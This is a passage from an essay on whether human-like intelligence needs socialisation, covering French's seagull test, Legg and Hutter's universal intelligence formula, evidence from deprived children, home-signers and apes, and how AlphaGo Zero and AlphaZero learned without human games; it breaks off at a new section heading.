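The psychologist Robert French built an argument on the same idea in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He imagines a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals and two philosophers try to define flight. Moving through the air isn't enough, since a thrown pebble does that. Clouds stay up without flying, and penguins have wings and feathers but can't fly. The philosophers give up on a definition and adopt a test. They track a seagull and a machine on two radar screens, and certify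 that the machine flies only if they can never tell which is which. The test correctly rejects bullets and soap bubbles, but it also rejects helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds. Probably only a seagull would pass, and perhaps only one from that island.

French accepted that any machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent. He objected that the test detects only "culturally-oriented human intelligence", so a machine that fails might still be very intelligent in some other way. Likewise, a helicopter can fly but would fail his "seagull test", which detects only flight like a seagull's.

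He thought the Turing test was this narrow because judges can ask questions whose answers depend on unconscious associations. A judge might invent names, which a machine couldn't look up, and ask a group of people to rate them from 0 to 10, such as "Flugblogs" for a breakfast cereal and "Flugly" for a child's teddy bear. The judge would then ask the two hidden candidates the same questions and identify as human the one whose ratings were closer to the group's average. Flugblogs is an awful name for a cereal because it brings to mind "ugh", "blob" and "bog". Flugly suits a teddy bear because it recalls "cuddly", and even its echo of "ugly" is rather endearing.

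Physical differences would show up in the same way. French imagines someone exactly like us but with eyes on their knees. Bicycles, long trousers and crowded corridors would mean something different to this person, and a judge could eventually detect this, though nobody thinks intelligence depends on where the eyes are. He concluded that a machine could pass the Turing test only if it had experienced the world as people do. In *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000), he wrote that the machine would have to be a physical, social and behavioural "carbon copy" of a person.

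Turney replied in 2001 that a simple program could find human-like answers to subcognitive questions by counting how often words occur together in 350 million web pages. *Why Co-occurrence Information Alone Is Not Sufficient to Answer Subcognitive Questions* (2001) reports that the program failed even on simple examples because it ignored context and how the words were related. But language models learn much more from text than which words occur together, and judges in short Turing tests now often mistake them for people. The earlier program's failure therefore doesn't show that a machine must live a human life to acquire human associations.

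In *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, Bruce Edmonds and Carlos Gershenson also treat the Turing test as a test of human intelligence only. They point out that an alien whose language we didn't know would fail it, and that a person with influenza might too. They also argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence, based on the "no free lunch" theorems, which establish that no learning method does better than any other across all possible situations. A method that does well in some must do worse in others. They infer that every intelligence suits particular goals and surroundings, as a rat's suits mazes.

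The theorems prove less than this because they weight every situation equally, including worlds where the past does not help predict the future. A method could fail in all of those worlds and still be general enough for any practical purpose in ours.

Edmonds and Gershenson agree with Collins, however, about what human intelligence requires. They think it is largely social, so a machine would need "a considerable period of acculturation" to pass the Turing test. French's view is similar, except that he also requires bodily experience. All three writers deny that human intelligence defines intelligence, but they accept something close to Collins's narrow claim.

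*Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) draws a lesson for engineers from the comparison with flight. For centuries, people who wanted to build flying machines copied birds, attaching beaks and trying to make wings flap, an idea that appears in Leonardo da Vinci's notebooks and in a 1911 textbook on aeroplane design. Hayes and Ford think this was reasonable while nobody knew which features of a bird mattered. But progress came when designers stated their goals without mentioning birds. The Wright brothers solved the problems of power, lift and stability one at a time, and used things that no bird has, such as launch catapults and vertical fins. Engineers discovered the aerofoil, the wing shape that provides lift, by experimenting with artificial wings, and nobody could recognise it in a gull's wing until they had done so.

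Hayes and Ford admit that aeroplanes also lag behind birds. An aeroplane can fly at three times the speed of sound, but they doubt that one will ever land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea. They say that computers may never master human conversation, but that this would not mean AI had failed.

The history of flight shows that the only known example of an ability can be a poor guide to other ways of achieving it. But the comparison with intelligence is imperfect, because anyone can see whether a machine is in the air, whereas people disagree about what would count as intelligence. Language models also fit the comparison less well, because their makers drew on the human example by training them on an enormous amount of human writing. The comparison therefore supports the idea that machines can reach a result by a different route, but it doesn't show that the route will avoid human society.

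### A definition that leaves people out

French thought that AI might need a theory of intelligence more than a test for it. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence for any agent, human or not. They collected psychologists' definitions, looked for what these had in common, and arrived at the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". On this view, reasoning and planning matter because they lead to success. Legg and Hutter add that other capacities might do so too, including some that people lack.

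Legg and Hutter considered a definition by the psychologist Anne Anastasi, for whom intelligence consists of the abilities a person needs to survive and advance in a particular culture. They replied that a culture is part of the agent's environment. They therefore treat society as one of the places where an agent may have to succeed, whereas Collins treats it as the source of the agent's intelligence.

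To turn the definition into a number, they picture an agent that exchanges signals with an environment. The agent sends actions, and the environment sends back observations and rewards. The rewards let the agent discover what the goal is, so it doesn't need to understand language, which Legg and Hutter thought too much to assume. The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E

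| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π (pi) | The agent, described by how it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ (mu) | An environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
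| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference computer |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity |
| Σ (sigma) | An instruction to add up the weighted rewards |
| Υ (upsilon) | The agent's score for universal intelligence |

Suppose there were only two environments. One is a game of guessing how a simple pattern continues. Its shortest program is 3 bits long, so its weight is 1/8. The other is a conversation that rewards apt remarks. Its shortest program is 6 bits long, so its weight is 1/64. Real programs would be much longer, but the calculation would be the same.

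A person earns 0.5 in the guessing game and 0.9 in the conversation. A program quite unlike a person earns 0.9 and 0.1. The person's score is 0.5/8 + 0.9/64, or about 0.077. The program's is 0.9/8 + 0.1/64, or about 0.114. By this measure, the program is about 1.5 times as intelligent as the person, although it can barely hold a conversation. Even perfect conversation would raise the person's score only to about 0.078.

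One objection is that nobody can calculate the score for the full set of environments. To be sure they had found the shortest program for an environment, researchers would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those may run for a very long time, and Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. Researchers may therefore find the shortest program without being able to confirm it. The formula can't be used as an exact test, but a definition can be correct even if nobody can apply it exactly.

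The choice of reference computer causes a more serious problem. Suppose the computer had conversation built in as a basic operation, so that the conversation took 3 bits and the guessing game took 6. The person would then score about 0.120 and the program about 0.027, although neither has changed. Changing the reference computer alters the complexity of any environment by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number may be large enough to reverse a ranking, as it is here. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure free of human bias, but the choice of computer can reintroduce it.

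Legg and Hutter justify giving simple environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal because the principle is advice about what to believe and gives no reason to think that success in a simple environment matters more than success in a complicated one. Comforting a bereaved friend involves another human mind, which would take an immensely long program to simulate, so the formula gives it almost no weight, though most people would give it much more. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), Legg and Hutter had already conceded that their test had "a few weaknesses", though they thought it captured the essentials.

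The reference computer affects only the weights, so on either computer the program is better at guessing patterns and the person is better at conversation. Anyone choosing between them for a particular job can look at the separate rewards and ignore the total.

### No single ranking

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept something close to Legg and Hutter's verbal definition of intelligence but deny that anyone can reduce it to one number. They argue that there are too many possible goals and environments and no principled way to sort and weight them. A machine might score 3.56 under one model and very differently under another that is just as plausible.

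They also think it arbitrary to choose humans as the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so they could be the standard instead. A human standard emphasises what people do easily, such as learning a language, and plays down their poor working memory and slow arithmetic. People also achieve their goals in only a few kinds of place, and most of their plans would fail at the bottom of the sea.

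Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that is far better than people at some things and far worse at others. It may also make mistakes that few people would make. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program gives it the wrong label. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 showed that these programs respond consistently to features that people can't see, which counts against critics who take such errors as proof that the programs never understood what they were labelling. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, they say, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has broad abilities.

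Collins also rejects the idea that intelligence is simply a matter of having more or less of it, but he and the two philosophers would still interpret a strange mistake differently. When a translation program mistranslates the sentence about the trophy and the suitcase, he sees a sign that it doesn't know the social world, while they would see a blind spot that may reveal little about its other abilities. Both interpretations can be right, depending on the machine's job. One strange mistake may expose a machine that has to take a person's place without anyone noticing, but a customer who needs a thousand pages of engineering manuals translated will want to know how many mistakes there are and how much they matter.

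In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, judge machine intelligence by comparison with people but do not require a machine to resemble them. According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, they hold that language models have general intelligence to the extent that individual people do. They look for competence in many fields and strong performance within them, but not for perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either. They regard the human brain as only one possible design.

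They assessed the evidence in three tiers. The first is adequate conversation, the second includes gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving, and the third is revolutionary discovery, which very few people ever achieve. They concluded that the leading models had reached the first two tiers.

To show that intelligence doesn't require an active body, they cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. He is a fair example of that, but he had grown up among other people, so his case is no evidence that a mind can do without society. Collins, who thinks that language depends very little on the body but heavily on social contact, could use the same example.

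Vannacci replied to this comment in a letter, objecting that Chen and his colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes and compare only their outputs. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works. But people designed language models, and Vannacci argues that the models' known mechanism, the statistical prediction of text, explains their behaviour without any need to assume they are intelligent. To establish that a machine has general intelligence, one would have to show that its known mechanism could not fully account for what it does.

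Vannacci is right that two systems can produce the same answer in very different ways. But the proposed requirement is impossible to meet, since whatever a machine does results from its mechanism. It would also leave no grounds for calling anyone intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. In any case, Vannacci's objection is about how to interpret a performance, and a correct proof is still correct if the machine that found it was only predicting text.

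### Who moves the goalposts

History partly supports the complaint that critics change the test whenever a machine passes it. Hayes and Ford recall that Blaise Pascal's mechanical calculator astonished European academics at a time when few people could do arithmetic. Fast mental calculation still counted as an intellectual talent some three hundred years later, during the Second World War. When Collins was at school, mental arithmetic was among the highest accomplishments, and for adults it was solving a very hard integral. Now that software does both, he says, the highest accomplishments are things that people find easy, such as speaking fluently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel repeat a quip attributed to John McCarthy, a founder of the field, that once something works, nobody calls it AI any more.

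The standard can also shift in ways that count against people. In the Loebner competition, an annual version of the Turing test, some judges mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-organised paragraphs.

Collins wants AI researchers to be the first to admit what their machines can't do, and he accuses some enthusiasts of moving the goalposts themselves. He says they use tricks to convince an audience when they should be seeking real fluency under the hardest questioning.

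His own criterion, a severe Turing test passed honestly, has not changed, although his examples have. He has a good reason for changing them, because once critics publish a puzzle, developers can work on that particular puzzle and the next machine can learn from online discussion of it. The complaint is fairer against critics who never say what would satisfy them.

Critics may also stop treating a task as a sign of general intelligence because they have learned something. This was a reasonable response to Deep Blue's victory at chess, for example, but anyone who responds this way has accepted that a machine can beat the best human player without thinking as people do. Each time critics drop a task for this reason, they accept that one more task that had seemed to require human-like intelligence does not.

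Enthusiasts can be just as vague. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said artificial general intelligence had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society pointed out that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. Musser (2026) observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term once appeared only in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. Without an agreed meaning, nobody can show that such an announcement is wrong.

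### What a definition can settle

In the European Union, producers may call a sparkling wine champagne only if it comes from the Champagne region of France. So no English wine is champagne, however good it is. But the rule doesn't help predict which wine people would prefer in a blind tasting.

Someone could reserve the word "intelligence" for what people acquire by growing up in society. Socialisation would then be necessary by definition, but the definition would not settle which problems an unsocialised machine can solve, or how well.

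A broad definition of intelligence doesn't refute Collins. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a machine might count as highly intelligent and still be unable to take a person's place in conversation. Whether it needed socialisation to take that place would still depend on the same evidence.

Being human-like affects performance when success depends on how people react. French's judge asks whether "Flugblogs" would be a good name for a breakfast cereal in order to expose a machine, but a company naming a cereal needs to answer the same question. French suggests similar questions about jokes, lines of poetry and advertising slogans. A sense of what the audience will find funny is essential to a comedian, unlike a seagull's habit of dipping, which has little to do with flying in general.

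A machine might acquire that sense without sharing the audience's associations, as long as it could predict them. Hayes and Ford describe a similar difference between two players in Turing's original game. A woman may say "crimson" because she sees the colour that way, and a man may say it because he has read that women use more colour words than men do, but the judge sees the same word in both cases. To keep this up, the man must know a great deal about how women speak. Whether he could learn enough by reading is a question of fact that we can't settle by defining intelligence.

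## Evidence from people and apes raised with and without human society

Collins holds that a brain produces human-like intelligence only within a society, and he points out that feral children do not develop normal human capacities. It would be unethical to raise a child in isolation to test this, so most of the evidence comes from cases of cruelty or accident. However, researchers did run one proper experiment in Romania's orphanages.

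Stories about children raised by wolves or monkeys are the weakest evidence. People have found lost children living near wild animals, but there is no eyewitness account of an animal feeding one. Usually no one knows what the child was like beforehand, and some parents may have abandoned a child because it already had a disability.

### Children who missed normal care

Genie is the pseudonym of a girl who came to the attention of social workers in Los Angeles in 1970, when she was 13. Her father had shut her in a bedroom since she was a toddler, tied her to a chair for much of the day and punished her for making a noise. She had almost no speech. Over the next few years the linguist Susan Curtiss and others watched her learn many words and string them together, but by most accounts she never mastered ordinary English grammar. *Contradictions and Unanswered Questions in the Genie Case* (1995),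 a critical review, found serious discrepancies in the published accounts of her language, so it isn't certain how much she learned. She was malnourished as well as isolated, and nobody could establish whether she had been disabled from birth, so her case can't show whether isolation, malnutrition or disability kept her from a normal command of grammar.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project has a much better design. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* describes how many institutions for orphaned and abandoned children have few caregivers and leave children alone for long periods. In 2001 researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions in Bucharest, at an average age of 22 months. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, they drew names from a hat to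 decide which half would move to foster families they had found and trained and which half would stay. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that the two groups did not differ significantly at the start in age, height, weight, head size or level of development. Later differences between the groups are therefore probably due to the placement.

*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports results at age 18 for 95 of the original children. Those randomly assigned to foster care had an average IQ of 73.5, compared with 64.7 for those assigned to stay in institutions. If foster care had made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in about one in 40 such trials. The benefit of family life may be larger than this gap, because the researchers let children change placements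 after the assignment, and some of those assigned to institutions later joined families.

Forty young Romanians who had never lived in an institution had an average IQ of 94.8. Their lead over the others is harder to interpret because nobody had assigned children to institutions at random. The institutionalised children may have had worse nutrition, even before birth, and *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment* warns that a child's height can recover fully while its thinking does not. Humphreys and colleagues could not rule out that better food also helped the foster children. But differences in height, weight and head size did not account for the gain in IQ. How securely a child was attached to a caregiver at three and a half accounted statistically for 71 per cent of it.

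The children who stayed in the institutions still had some society, since they lived among other children and adults looked after them. The trial is good evidence that attentive care improves a child's later intelligence, but it doesn't show what a person would be like with no society at all. The only evidence on that comes from cases like Genie's.

### Growing up without a language

Deaf home-signers have had human company, but they cannot hear the speech around them and have never had a proper chance to learn a sign language. *Creating a communication system from scratch* explains that such children make up their own gestures to communicate, pointing at things and miming actions.

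Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, tested four home-signers in Nicaragua, aged 20 to 29, who had jobs and could tell which banknotes were worth more. They held up fingers to report how many objects were pictured on a card. They were always right up to three. With larger numbers they were usually close, but gave the exact answer only 44 per cent of the time, even when they could look for as long as they liked. When one of them retold a story about ten sheep, he held up nine fingers.

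They had the same trouble when they didn't need to report a number. In some tasks they had to lay out as many poker chips as the experimenter had, and in others they had to knock back as many times as they had felt knocks on their fist. For numbers above three, they were right 33 per cent of the time. Four hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school scored 91 per cent, and two deaf users of American Sign Language scored 94 per cent. So neither deafness nor a lack of schooling explains the result.

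The home-signers did understand that a collection has an exact number. They changed their answer when the experimenter removed an object from a box, and nearly always kept it when she only stirred the contents. They lacked a reliable way to find the number, such as counting. Spaepen and colleagues leave open which part of language makes the difference, and suggest that written numerals, tally marks or an abacus might serve the same purpose.

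Four people is a very small sample, though these four did not know one another. Their results are hard to reconcile with the view that taking part in society is what matters. They took part every day, among people who counted, and still did not acquire exact large numbers. They lacked a particular tool that their neighbours used all the time but couldn't pass on by gesture. Nor is social life necessary for handling exact numbers, since a pocket calculator does it perfectly without any.

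Late access to language may do wider damage than this. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (2025) reports that it harms people's grasp of even the numbers from one to three, which the Nicaraguan adults handled well. Language may also help people understand one another. If Ana leaves her keys on the table and someone moves them to a drawer while she is out, most people expect her to look on the table, because they realise she has a false belief. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports that adult home-signers in Nicaragua did not learn to understand false beliefs from watching how people behave, although they were sociable and showed none of the social difficulties typical of autism.

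### A new language in Nicaragua

Few deaf Nicaraguans had met one another before the late 1970s, when special schools in Managua began to bring deaf children together in large numbers. The teachers focused on spoken Spanish and lip-reading, with little success. Outside lessons, the children pooled the gestures they had used at home, and within a few years they had a common system of signs. Younger children who arrived in the 1980s learned it from the older ones and made it more regular, and it became Nicaraguan Sign Language.

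The psychologist Ann Senghas and two colleagues showed in 2004 how younger children changed Nicaraguan Sign Language. They asked signers to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a street. The first generation tended to show the rolling and the descent in a single movement, much as hearing people do when they gesture. Later generations more often made one sign for "roll" and another for "down". Separate signs are more useful because signers can combine them with others to describe, say, rolling upwards.

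The language may also have changed how its users understood other people. Jennie Pyers and Senghas found in 2009 that the older signers had few signs for mental states such as knowing, and did worse than the younger ones on false-belief tests. About two years later, the older signers had learned more of these signs and did better on the tests.

No adult could have taught the first pupils this language, because it did not yet exist. This fits Collins's view that language belongs to groups, but it also shows that a group can produce a language without inheriting one. The children started with human brains and experience of communicating with their families. An isolated child can also invent some grammar. *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* follows a Nicaraguan boy called Julio from the age of seven to twelve, as his picture-like handshapes began to mark grammatical differences.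 He had very little contact with Nicaraguan Sign Language, and most of his family did not engage with him much.

### Toddlers, apes and ravens

People might learn so much from society because they are generally cleverer than other animals, or because they are unusually good at learning from others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tried to distinguish these explanations by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward when its container moved. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze. The table gives the percentage of correct responses, overall and on three single tasks.

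| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The children were no better than chimpanzees at the physical tasks as a whole, and much worse at using a stick. They did much better at the social tasks, especially learning from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people evolved special skills for absorbing what their group knows, and that these skills lead to all the others. They call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis. It predicts that a child growing up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities, but they did not test this.

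Herrmann and colleagues mention another possible explanation for the pattern, which is that people may be good at reasoning about whatever they can't see, including other people's thoughts. The children also did better at some physical tasks that involved hidden causes, such as working out from a rattle which cup held the reward. Having human testers might have helped the children too, though the apes had grown up in close contact with people and were bolder than the children with new people and objects.

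The comparison also can't separate what children are born with from what they learn in their first two and a half years. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses Kliesch's hypothesis about how upbringing might produce part of the difference. Human babies become mentally alert long before they can move around, so they spend months watching the people who care for them, while young chimpanzees can go and explore. Both may keep these habits of learning later in life.

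Very different brains can produce similar test results. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports that ravens can match great apes in both sets of skills, although the ancestors of birds and apes separated about 300 million years ago.

Several researchers have tried giving apes a human upbringing. In 1966 the psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner took in a young chimpanzee called Washoe and used American Sign Language with her. They credited her with more than a hundred signs. In 1973 Herbert Terrace began a similar project with another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and at first thought that Nim was forming sentences. He changed his mind after seeing on videotape that Nim often copied what his teacher had just signed and that his longer sequences were mostly repetition. Defenders of ape language objected that Nim had not had a normal childhood, since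 he had dozens of teachers and many hours of classroom drill.

Collins says that neither ape got very far with language, "almost certainly" because they lacked the right kind of brain and the anatomy for speech. Speech anatomy can't be the whole reason, since their teachers had them sign. He thinks computers are more promising in this respect. But if so much depends on how the learner is built, a machine built differently from a child might need a different upbringing, or much less of one.

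### Knowledge that nobody could work out alone

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their achievements less to individual cleverness than to knowledge that builds up over generations. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers gathered and ground nardoo too, but they left out other steps in the traditional preparation, which protect against a substance in the plant that destroys vitamin B1. They grew weaker while eating large amounts of it, and both men died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

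The explorers had strong reasons to solve this problem and several weeks to do it, but nothing about the plant shows that it needs such careful treatment. A cook can follow the recipe without knowing why it works, just as the laser builders hung a capacitor upside down without knowing why that worked.

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who worked on the comparison with apes, likens the growth of culture to a ratchet. Each generation learns what earlier ones discovered, adds to it and rarely slips back. He attributes this to what he calls shared intentionality, the ability to take on a goal or an experience together with someone else. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* objects that the benefits of such cooperation today don't explain why it evolved in our ancestors and not in those of chimpanzees. Biologists also disagree about why the human brain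 roughly tripled in size. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* describes two rival theories, one emphasising competition between people trying to outwit one another and the other learning from others.

Whichever theory is right about evolution, Henrich's main point is hard to dispute for the best human performance. A leading mathematician working without any inherited mathematics would probably not even reinvent fractions. But this shows a need for accumulated knowledge, which people get from others partly because a lifetime is too short to rediscover it. A written recipe would have saved Burke and Wills if they had followed it. A machine that could read every such recipe, or try millions of alternatives, might need much less contact with others.

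### Chollet and Yudkowsky on runaway machine intelligence

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on, in what he called an intelligence explosion. François Chollet argued against the idea in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. In his view, a person's intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a civilisation as well as a brain. He cited feral children as evidence, including Saturday Mthiyane, a South African boy who was said to have lived among monkeys until he was about five and who never learned to speak. Chollet also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve anything exceptional. He concluded that improving a single machine's "brain" would soon bring little benefit, because most human problem-solving ability lies outside any one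 mind, in a civilisation that improves gradually.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned about an intelligence explosion, replied the same year with a comparison to sight. The part of the brain that handles vision doesn't develop properly in an animal raised in the dark, because young animals have always had light and their genes could come to rely on it. This doesn't mean the ability to see is stored in the light. Children have likewise always had people around them, so evolution had no reason to produce a brain that could develop without them. The fact that it didn't is no evidence that such a mind is impossible, and engineers often build things that evolution never did, such as cars.

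Yudkowsky added that human civilisation had no outside teacher and that people built it up among themselves, which he compared to self-play. The children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language are a small example of this, though they did it as a group, which is also Chollet's point.

Yudkowsky's reply works well against the argument from feral children. Charles Nelson, one of the leaders of the Bucharest project, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2022) that the early brain is "sitting there waiting for a set of instructions about how to develop". A brain that evolved to depend on such instructions will suffer without them, but nobody has to build a machine that depends on them in the same way. The reply is weaker against Chollet's point about civilisation, since healthy adult brains did not help Burke and Wills with nardoo. Chollet was also writing about how fast machines could improve themselves.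 Even if no machine needs a childhood, he might be right that self-improvement takes laboratories, colleagues and years of experiments.

Human thought depends on vitamin B1, and people who go without it for long enough become confused and die, but a computer doesn't need it. Some of what deprived children lack, such as food, affection and relief from fear, may likewise be needed only to keep a growing brain healthy. These children also lack information, which a machine would have to get from somewhere. Genie lacked both, so her case can't separate their effects. The Bucharest trial can't fully separate them either, because a foster mother who comforts a child also talks to it.

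The home-signers come closest to a case of people who lacked information but not company. They had families and friends, and they did as well as their hearing siblings and friends at imagining how an object would look when rotated. Their difficulty with exact numbers therefore seems to come from a lack of information, and a machine can have number words or numerals without having anyone to talk to.

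## Machines trained with and without human examples

The home-signers had company but lacked information. Engineers can separate the two more cleanly than happens in human lives, by removing human examples from a machine's training, keeping the task the same and comparing how well the machine does with and without them. This is the closest thing in this debate to a controlled test. However, it mainly tests learning from records, because some of these machines studied games that people had played but none of them lived among people.

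### Chess by calculation

The first famous victory of a machine over a chess champion did not clearly test whether a machine must be socialised like a human to match the best human performance. Collins thinks Hubert Dreyfus's failed prediction about chess was less wrong than it appears. A machine would have to be many times bigger than the universe to follow every possible game to the end, and everyone was surprised that looking a little further ahead was enough to win.

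Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its search was as unhuman as Collins says, but much of its chess knowledge came from people. Silver, Hubert and colleagues explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that programs of this type judge a position by features that grandmasters worked out by hand. Stockfish, a later program with a similar design, uses features such as king safety and pawn structure, along with a carefully tuned book of openings. Deep Blue's victory therefore did not show that a machine could play that well without using what people had learned about chess.

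### Go with and without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how DeepMind trained its program AlphaGo. One neural network learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. A second network learned to predict the winner, and a search program used both networks to choose moves. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

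For the next program, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind left out the human games. Its training repeats a loop:

1. A single network starts with random connection strengths. For any position, it gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. At first these numbers are worthless.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 short simulations of how the game might continue. It favours moves that the network rates highly or that it has rarely tried, and the network estimates the value of each new position it reaches. The moves it visits most often are usually better than the network's first choice, because the search has looked ahead.
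3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules decide who won.
4. A training procedure adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those of the search, and its estimates come closer to the actual result.
5. The adjusted network guides the next round of searches, so the next games are better and the network has better games to learn from.

The training procedure tries to make the following number as small as possible:

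l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result, v is the network's estimate of it, π is the share of the search's visits each move received, and p is the probability the network gave that move. The last term discourages large connection strengths, which would make the network more likely to memorise particular games.

Suppose the network gave a player a slight advantage, v = 0.2, and the player lost, so z = −1. The first term is (−1.2)², or 1.44. An estimate of −0.9 would have reduced it to 0.01. Suppose also that the network gave two possible moves probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, while the search gave them 0.6 and 0.4 of its visits. The second term is then about 1.42. It would fall to 0.67, its lowest possible value, if the network's probabilities matched the search's proportions. The game's result and the search provide the targets for training, so nobody has to tell the program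 which move a good player would choose.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. This score exaggerates the benefit of leaving out human examples, because DeepMind had also improved the network's design. When Silver and colleagues tested two of the design changes separately, each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

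They therefore ran a fairer comparison, training a network of the same design to predict moves in a large collection of human games. When tested on games between professionals, the human-trained network predicted 54.3 per cent of the moves and the self-taught one predicted 49.0 per cent. But the self-taught network was a much stronger player, and beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

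This comparison is limited because the human-trained network only imitated human games and never practised. AlphaGo Master started from human games, then improved through practice by the same method as AlphaGo Zero, and beat leading professionals 60–0 online. After 29 million practice games over 40 days, a larger AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11. Master also used some hand-made features, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, but those games clearly gave it no lasting advantage. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", and Silver and colleagues suggest that expert examples may even limit how good a machine can become.

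AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. Later it found corner sequences that professionals use, and then came to play previously unknown variations more often. But it learned some things in an unusual order. Human beginners soon learn about "ladders", long chains of forced captures across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

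These results are also relevant to Joseph Henrich's argument that people rely on knowledge built up over generations. Players accumulated their knowledge of Go over thousands of years, and no individual could have worked it all out alone. A machine worked it out in days because it could play millions of games. The self-taught network's first choice matched the professionals' move about half the time, which suggests that much of the professionals' skill comes from the structure of the game and would be much the same in any culture that played it well.

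### Chess and shogi from the rules alone

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Silver and colleagues removed some assumptions that suited only Go, such as the assumption that rotating the board doesn't change a position's value. They trained a separate network for each game, starting from random play.

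AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. Its full chess training lasted nine hours and 44 million games, on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, with one minute per move, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. In shogi, after 12 hours and 24 million games of training, it beat the champion program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws. The best chess programs had already been stronger than any person for years.

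AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, whereas Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero compensated by concentrating on the most promising moves, which Silver and colleagues call arguably more "human-like". Collins likewise says that learning from one's own games is a bit more like the human way of becoming good at chess. So AlphaZero, which had studied no human games, resembled a human player more closely in some respects than Deep Blue, which had advice from grandmasters. A machine's resemblance to people therefore need not depend on its contact with them.

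AlphaZero's abilities remained narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The same method works for different games, but each game needs its own network, trained from scratch.

### A game that needed human replays

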